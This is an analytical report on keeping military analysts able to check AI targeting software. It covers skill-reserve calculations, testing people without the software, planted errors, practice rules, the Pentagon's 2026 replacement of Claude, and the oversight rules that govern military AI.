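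If a supplier withdraws and nothing replaces its software, the outage could last for months, and the formula for fading skill and delayed training matters much more. But the force may get notice, and if it starts training people immediately, they could be ready before it loses the software.

A force therefore cannot judge its readiness from the share of time its software works, because that share could be the same for software that fails for a few hours every day and software that fails for months at a time. In the illustration, a first unit of skill is worth the same whether or not the software is working today if outages come and go at random, but more than twice as much during an outage as at other times if outages tend to last. The organisation then has more reason to start training as soon as an outage begins.

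### Accepting more false alarms

Analysts who lose their software can also compensate by objecting more readily. In the illustration, analysts who had relied on the best software catch 21.5 percent of errors at the start of an outage if they object to 5 percent of sound work. With the same skill, they catch 50.6 percent of errors if they object to 20 percent of sound work.

Suppose a cell receives 200 nominations, of which 10 are wrong. At the lower rate, the analysts stop two of the wrong ones and hold up about 10 of the 190 good ones. At the higher rate, they stop five and hold up 38. If the cell can wait a day for another photograph of each target it holds up, the higher rate may be worth the extra delays. It would be a terrible choice for an air-defence crew, who would let a fifth of the real missiles through.

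A force also needs a smaller reserve if it plans to accept more false alarms. To catch 90 percent of errors without software, people need a skill level of 8.31 if they can object to only 5 percent of sound work, but 4.26 if they can object to 20 percent. A rule allowing more false alarms would be easy to write but hard to follow in a war, when someone has to find time to recheck the held targets while commanders are asking for more strikes.

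### Measuring what people can do alone

A force must test its analysts without their software to find out how much skill they have. Gan and Gan recommend first specifying the error analysts should catch, such as a civilian building listed as a military one, and deciding what information they would still have in an outage. The analysts then judge cases they have not seen before, some with the error and some without. If real errors are too rare, the testers can plant some.

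The test cases should resemble those that people would face when the software fails. If the software tends to fail in unfamiliar terrain, a test on familiar terrain will overstate the analysts' ability. A generous time limit will too. Gan and Gan measure accuracy but not speed, and an analyst who does well with an afternoon for each building may do badly with 72 seconds.

In the illustration, staff who normally use the middle software catch 50 percent of errors without it, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Their *d′* is 1.645, and its square is 2.71. The squared *d′* of untrained people would be 0.25, so training and experience account for the other 2.46. To catch 90 percent of errors at the same false-alarm rate, the staff would need a *d′* of 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93. Its square is 8.56, or 8.31 above the untrained score. They would therefore need about 3.4 times as much skill from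 training and experience as they have.

A test with 100 cases that contain the error and 100 that don't would be enough to reveal this gap. It would measure the square of *d′* with a standard error of about 0.8, so testers could easily tell 2.71 from 8.56. But they could not detect the loss from a single period without practice, which is only 0.37 in this example. To detect the decline, they would have to wait longer between tests, use more cases or combine the results of many analysts.

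Increasing the number of sound cases from 100 to 400 lowers the standard error of *d′* from about 0.25 to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of false alarms. Sound cases should also be easier to collect than realistic errors are to invent, though someone still has to confirm that each one is sound.

The reserve formula uses *q*, how quickly people lose skill, and *L*, how long new analysts take to become competent. Repeated tests, together with records of how much people practised, would provide an estimate of *q*. Training records would provide an estimate of *L*.

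The force should also test the software alone and people working with it. If the squared *d′* of people with the software is lower than the squared *d′* of people alone plus that of the software alone, people may be deferring to the software, or both may be relying on the same information. The combined score can also fall short when the software only approves or rejects a target, because people can't see how confident it is.

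None of these tests would prove that the software caused a loss of skill. Gan and Gan propose introducing the software to teams in random order and testing how every team performs without it, both before and after its introduction. A force that is already introducing software unit by unit could do this fairly easily, but it would have to start before all the units had the software.

### When the Pentagon removed Claude

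In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace an important AI supplier. Anthropic's Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised in classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic would not allow the military to use it for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused to accept limits on lawful uses. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 27 February, a day before the air campaign against Iran began, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon got six months to phase it out. Fortune reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said its leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised how dependent they might be on one supplier.

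According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one model for another takes only minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes far longer. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven because it used prompts and automated tasks that developers had built with Anthropic's coding tool. In Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. Others delayed the change because they were still using Claude, and one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement.

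The change was quicker than that estimate. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers allowed on its most classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. By 10 September it had moved about 90 percent of the classified work, and had moved Maven "months ago", Michael told reporters, including Vincent. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported later that month that Anthropic had lost in court. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). It had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was in too many systems, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a South Korean summary of the same report.

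This was a mild test of the human reserve. The staff had months of notice, kept using Claude during the war, and mostly moved to another model instead of working without one. The people who went back to Excel were in the situation closest to the modeled outage, but no public report gives the number of errors they caught. The episode shows that the Pentagon can replace a supplier in about seven months, but it gives little evidence of whether analysts could do the work without AI.

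It is also unclear whether the new models are better at finding errors. Michael told Vincent that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok far faster. But in March a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, according to the report in Air Force Times. Testing all the models on the same cases could have settled this, but there may have been no earlier score for comparison, at least for target lists. Defense One reported that an Anthropic official worried mainly that the company had not validated its model for compiling these lists.

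Michael now thinks it was a mistake to rely on one AI model, whichever company made it. Using several is a sensible protection against losing a supplier, and in Gan and Gan's model another source of checks can reduce the human reserve a force needs. Several AI models are less help against jamming, because analysts who reach them all through the same network will lose them all when it fails. Croxton reported that Maven replaced several other systems, so analysts also have fewer to fall back on. AI models also tend to make the same mistakes, so models from eight suppliers are not as good as eight independent checkers.

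### Failures nobody notices

Everyone at the Pentagon knew that Claude was going. Gan and Gan's reserve calculation likewise starts when people recognise that the software has failed. But software can keep running while it misses more and more errors, perhaps because the enemy has changed its camouflage or the war has moved to a region where nobody has tested it. Analysts who don't know this have no reason to search harder or hold more targets, so their reserve of skill goes unused.

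Some of the staff involved in the Minab strike may have been in this position, if they did expect Maven to warn them about old intelligence. The British breast-screening readers certainly had skill they failed to use, because they found far fewer of the cancers the software had missed when they worked with it than when they worked alone. So people could do worse during an unnoticed failure than the simulated outage suggests, even if they had practised enough to cope with a known one.

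Changing models makes this more likely. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, told Scientific American that people would look for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made new ones. Staff who had learned Claude's weaknesses best would be the most affected. Before the ban, people familiar with the systems told Defense One that operators would have to recheck that any replacement worked as they expected. They may have to do this often, because the Pentagon's AI strategy requires it to adopt new models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation capacity to match.

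Gan and Gan suggest regularly testing the software on new cases from current work. A large decline in its performance should be easy to see. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, software with a *d′* of 4 would catch about 99 of 100 planted errors, but only about 80 if its *d′* fell to 2.5. However, testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, so the test won't include an enemy's new decoy until somebody has recognised one.

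The model also assumes that people and software provide independent evidence. If both rely on the same outdated database, their agreement means little, and adding their scores counts the same record twice. Analysts could then do well in a test that gave them current data and still approve the wrong building as a target in wartime. To avoid this mismatch, the test would have to use the data they would have in wartime, including its faults.

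Better software might even make expertise more valuable, for example by finding faint traces of activity that only an experienced analyst could interpret. A force would then have more reason to train people as its software improved. It could test this by measuring whether the software helps skilled analysts more than unskilled ones. Gan and Gan's result may also fail if the cell can only tolerate false alarms on fewer than about 2.3 percent of good targets, though it still holds if the software alone can catch at least half of the errors.

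Finally, errors may become more common when the software fails. For example, jamming that cuts off an analyst's software could also leave the target list out of date. A force that had planned only to minimise its average losses, assuming a constant error rate, would then have too small a reserve. A force that had planned to guarantee catching half of the errors could still catch half, but more errors would get through.

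## What keeps people able to check the machine?

Nuclear plants and airlines require a minimum amount of practice, and airports slip images of fake bombs into their scanners to see whether staff notice. Armed forces could use both methods for the people who check AI. Airport records show that planted threats are a good measure of how well people search. Laboratory experiments suggest that planted threats also help people search a little better, but only for the kinds of target planted. Less evidence supports exercises without AI, redesigned staffs or courses in how AI works. The best-known rules on military AI call for training, but they don't require people to show what they can do without the software.

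### Minimum practice

The US Code of Federal Regulations requires nuclear reactor operators to stay in practice by working at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the job every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under a qualified operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before working normally again. Gan and Gan describe a similar rule for airline pilots, who must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days.

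Both rules count activity, which is easy to record but may involve little practice. A reactor operator can spend a shift watching steady readings, and a pilot can make three landings while leaving most of each flight to the autopilot. The nuclear rules therefore also list specific tasks. Every year, operators must practise controlling the steam generators or their water supply by hand and dealing with a loss of electrical power. Every two years, they must practise for the failure of an automatic control system. They can do much of this on a simulator that closely resembles their plant, and they must pass a practical test every year.

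A targeting cell that copied only the rule on shifts would achieve little, because analysts could meet it by reviewing images that Maven had already marked. The rule would have to specify a skill, such as searching unmarked images for missile launchers.

The evidence that minimum practice requirements preserve skills is indirect. Airline pilots who had flown more recently did better in simulator studies, but those studies did not compare pilots under different requirements. A military force would also have to work out its own minimums, because skill at searching photographs may fade at a different rate from skill at running a reactor.

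The time required is easier to estimate. If each of 20 analysts spent seven 8-hour shifts a quarter searching images by hand, that would take 56 hours per analyst, or about 11 percent of a quarter's work at 40 hours a week. The cell would give up the time of about two full-time analysts, but not all of their output, since analysts searching by hand would still find some targets.

There also need to be consequences for missing the minimum hours of practice. The Navy's ships in Japan kept sailing with expired training certificates because headquarters rescheduled the training. Commanders at war would want to make similar exceptions for analysts. They could let analysts fall behind during a busy month and then make up the hours under supervision, as reactor operators do, but someone outside the unit would have to track the hours.

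### Planted errors

Airport security screeners search X-ray images for bombs that almost never appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that people are more likely to miss threats when threats are rare, and that screeners would get little feedback without the fakes. When a screener presses the alarm button, the software immediately shows whether the image contained a fake. If it did, the screener checks the bag again with the fake removed.

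*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million fake threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security, and the screeners found 79 percent of the items. Screeners who spotted more fake images also did better in the covert tests. By the study's estimate, a screener one standard deviation above average at spotting the fake images would find roughly 85 percent of the prohibited items.

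The fakes therefore measure the skill that matters, but they overstate it. Screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the smuggled items, perhaps because some fakes look artificial. In earlier research at another airport, screeners considered about a third of the images unrealistic.

Each screener had to see about 100 fakes to get a usable score, meaning that about 70 percent of the variation between screeners reflected real differences in ability. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80 percent if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 80 percent took 214 fakes on average. The number needed rose over the four years as screeners caught more of the fakes and their scores bunched together near the top. They may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the pictures.

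These scanners did not detect explosives automatically, so the study tested how well people search without automated help. It doesn't show whether planted errors would be a good measure of how well people check software that marks suspicious items.

Planted errors may also make people better at searching. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T on only one screen in ten. When the researchers added 50 screens and showed the answer after each one, the students found more of the Ts on the other screens. In a later experiment, 32 students looked for either a T or an O. They found 76 percent of the targets with such screens added and 68 percent without them.

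When every added screen contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other one. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often on the added screens. If analysts behave like these students, a cell that planted only wrong coordinates would make its analysts better at catching wrong coordinates, but no better at noticing that a supposed command post was really a clinic.

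To use this method in target review, testers could copy an old nomination and change one detail, such as replacing the latest photograph with one taken before the building became a school. The European airport added fakes to about 3 percent of bags. At that rate, an analyst who reviewed 50 nominations a day would see 100 planted errors in a little over three months.

Planting errors among live targets carries a danger that airports don't face. If a screener misses a fake gun, nothing happens, but if an analyst approves a fake target and the software passes it on, someone may bomb it. The software would have to withdraw each planted case as soon as the analyst decided. A separate queue of past cases with no connection to any firing unit would be safer, though analysts might take more care with these than with their daily work.

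Planted errors can also teach bad habits. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the software tells them it contains no fake, so airports still need covert tests with real objects. An analyst might similarly dismiss a strange record as another test. The airport's data had no usable count of false alarms. A force that rewarded analysts only for catching errors would encourage them to object too often, so it would also need to count the valid targets they delayed.

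### Working without the software

A force can also make people do the whole job by hand from time to time. Some military specialists already do this for a single skill. Australian gunners check the computer's firing data against maps, and US Navy navigators learn to find a ship's position from the stars.

An exercise without AI can quickly expose practical problems, such as nobody knowing where the unit stores its older imagery. An annual exercise is less likely to preserve skills, because people can lose much of a skill within months. If it lasted five days, it would also give analysts only 40 hours of practice a year, whereas a reactor operator works at least 224 hours a year on shift.

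Shorter, more frequent sessions would probably work better, and they need not use live intelligence. Gan and Gan cite research by McGaghie and colleagues (2011) in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. Analysts could get reliable feedback by practising on old cases where later evidence has established what a building was used for. But Gan and Gan caution that designed exercises may not reproduce the variety of routine work. Trainers tend to choose clear, interesting cases, but analysts also need to see many dull ones.

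Independent teams would give people practice during a war. A small group could analyse a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answers, then compare its results with the software's. The group would need to do its own analysis first because working with AI led even experienced breast-screening readers to miss cancers they could find alone.

The number of staff needed depends on the size of the sample. A random 5 percent of the roughly 340 targets that American forces struck each day in Iran would have been 17 cases. If two analysts each spent two hours on every case, the work would have occupied about six people on 12-hour shifts. The sample should also include images in which the software found nothing, because a target it misses is never nominated.

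Such a team could find kinds of error that nobody had thought to plant. It could also take over some of the work if the software failed. It would preserve some of the variety of thinking that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear armed forces will lose by relying on similar models. But the team would need its own sources, or it could repeat the software's mistakes.

Commanders would also have to decide whether to delay a strike until the team had finished. If they went ahead, they could still learn from the sample that the software was getting worse, but too late to protect the people in that building.

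### Choosing which skills to keep

No force can practise every task by hand. Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, calls for a "competence line" that sets out which tasks machines should do, which tasks people and machines should share, and which skills soldiers must be able to use without a machine's help. Commanders would then train and test their soldiers to match. Reid wants the Army to use AI widely, but argues that soldiers must be able to fight when it is wrong, unavailable or not good enough.

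In a targeting cell, software could forward requests to the firing unit with little loss of human expertise. Analysts and software might share the search for vehicles, as long as analysts regularly got some images the software hadn't marked. People would decide for themselves how much harm to civilians an attack could justify.

Another Modern War Institute article, which draws on its authors' use of AI for planning, bases its argument on Army doctrine. Under that doctrine, the commander frames the problem, chooses the approach and accepts the risk, while the staff does supporting work such as keeping running estimates and comparing options. The article argues that AI should be used for the supporting work but not for the commander's part.

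That rule is easy to apply, but it overlooks that commanders learn partly by writing estimates as junior officers. Software could write the estimates on most days while lieutenants still wrote some for practice. Reid's line allows for this better, because it starts from what soldiers need to be able to do.

Leaving the choice entirely to local commanders may still be unwise. They have good reason to protect the skills their unit needs this year, but little reason to protect those a lieutenant will need in ten years, when both will have left the unit. A service-wide list could protect those skills, and commanders could add to it. The list should describe errors that people must be able to catch, such as an out-of-date record, because a list based on the weaknesses of one AI model would soon need rewriting.

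### Smaller staffs and longer postings

Richards and Arrington propose changing the organisation itself, with smaller staffs that mainly coordinate information. They want the Pentagon to test this by trying alternative designs in one headquarters.

Such a trial could settle some questions quickly. Testers could plant flaws in plans, cut the network for a day or remove a section chief without warning, then compare how the smaller staff and a conventional one coped.

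But the Pentagon would learn little from a trial in one headquarters about where future experts will come from. The officers in the trial would have learned to judge estimates in conventional staffs, so the new design could score well because they already had skills that new officers would no longer learn under it. To find out whether the design still produces experts, the Pentagon would have to follow the trial's junior officers into their next jobs and compare them with officers who had served in larger staffs. That would take years, and officials might copy the design elsewhere before the results arrived.

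A smaller staff would also depend more on each expert, which strengthens the case for longer postings. If an analyst takes a year to learn a region, a two-year posting provides one year of expert work and a three-year posting provides two. The Army often moved Patriot crew members on before they became proficient.

Longer postings have drawbacks, since future generals need varied experience and an officer who stays in one job may miss promotion. It would be easier to give long postings to civilians and to warrant officers, who are technical specialists. The Navy took a similar approach to celestial navigation.

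Time in a post helps only if people keep using the skill. Analysts who work together for years can also come to share assumptions, so a force that lengthened its postings would need an independent team more.

### Courses in how AI works

Courses are probably the easiest of these measures to introduce, because they take people away from their work only briefly. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) argues for teaching "AI literacy" to every analyst who combines intelligence from different sources. Analysts would learn to ask which questions a tool can answer, whether its training data resemble the case in front of them, and what its output represents (a forecast, for example, does not prove that one thing caused another). They would not learn to build or run AI tools.

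The essay distinguishes software that does faster what an analyst could have done by hand, such as sorting reports, from software that finds patterns an analyst might never have found. Evaluating those patterns takes more training, because people often cannot work out the answer themselves and compare it with the machine's.

Some people might hope such courses could replace expertise in a region or a type of weapon. If software recognises vehicles better than people do, a force could teach analysts how the software fails and spend less on teaching them about vehicles. The courses would also cost much less than training regional experts for years.

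The essay opposes that trade and calls for more training in analysis alongside AI literacy, partly because many intelligence questions concern events with no close precedent, for which AI may have too little relevant data. The essay's own questions also require knowledge of the subject. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston that would not perform well on images of Russia or Germany. An analyst who has taken a course would know to ask where the training images came from. To judge whether the difference matters for a particular building, the analyst would also need to know what buildings in the new region look like.

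The essay relies on policy reports and academic articles, and does not test whether analysts who take such a course catch more errors. There is some reason to doubt that they would, because planted errors misled doctors in the trial even though they had taken an AI course. A force could find out by giving the course to a random half of a group of analysts and then testing everyone on the same flawed outputs. If it included both experts and beginners, it would also learn whether the course can make up for missing expertise.

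### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general law on the competence of people who oversee AI. As Gan and Gan explain, it requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act does not specify how people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage without it. It also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not bind a targeting cell that uses such systems.

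The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for training in what the weapons can and cannot do. Because the directive deals with weapons, it does not clearly cover software that only nominates targets or drafts plans.

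The political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 is broader but not legally binding. It asks governments to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Neither 2023 text requires testing how well people judge without the software. Someone could meet the training requirements in both by learning how a system works, while losing the ability to do the work it automates.

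ARI wants Congress to go further and require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must react quickly, which would probably include Patriot.

A five-second delay might prevent the most automatic approvals, but it would not help someone who couldn't recognise the mistake. Even people who know what they are looking for may not use extra time well. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to wait before answering and still missed more targets when targets were rare.

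ARI also proposes that developers document each system's training data, known failures and suitable uses before the military buys it. This would give analysts some of the facts they need to ask the questions an AI literacy course teaches. ARI considers a system's design more important than its operators' skill, because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a force starts using the system. Design matters, but documents written before purchase can't cover tricks an enemy invents later.

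The rules for reactor operators are a more complete model. A licence covers one plant and only the controls it names, and operators must keep practising and pass a practical test every year. The Code of Federal Regulations also allows the nuclear regulator to test operators itself instead of accepting the company's word. A similar qualification for people who check targets could cover one region and specified kinds of error, and require a yearly test that includes work without the software. An examiner from outside the unit should run that test, because Navy captains who judged their own officers had qualified many whose ship handling worried independent inspectors.
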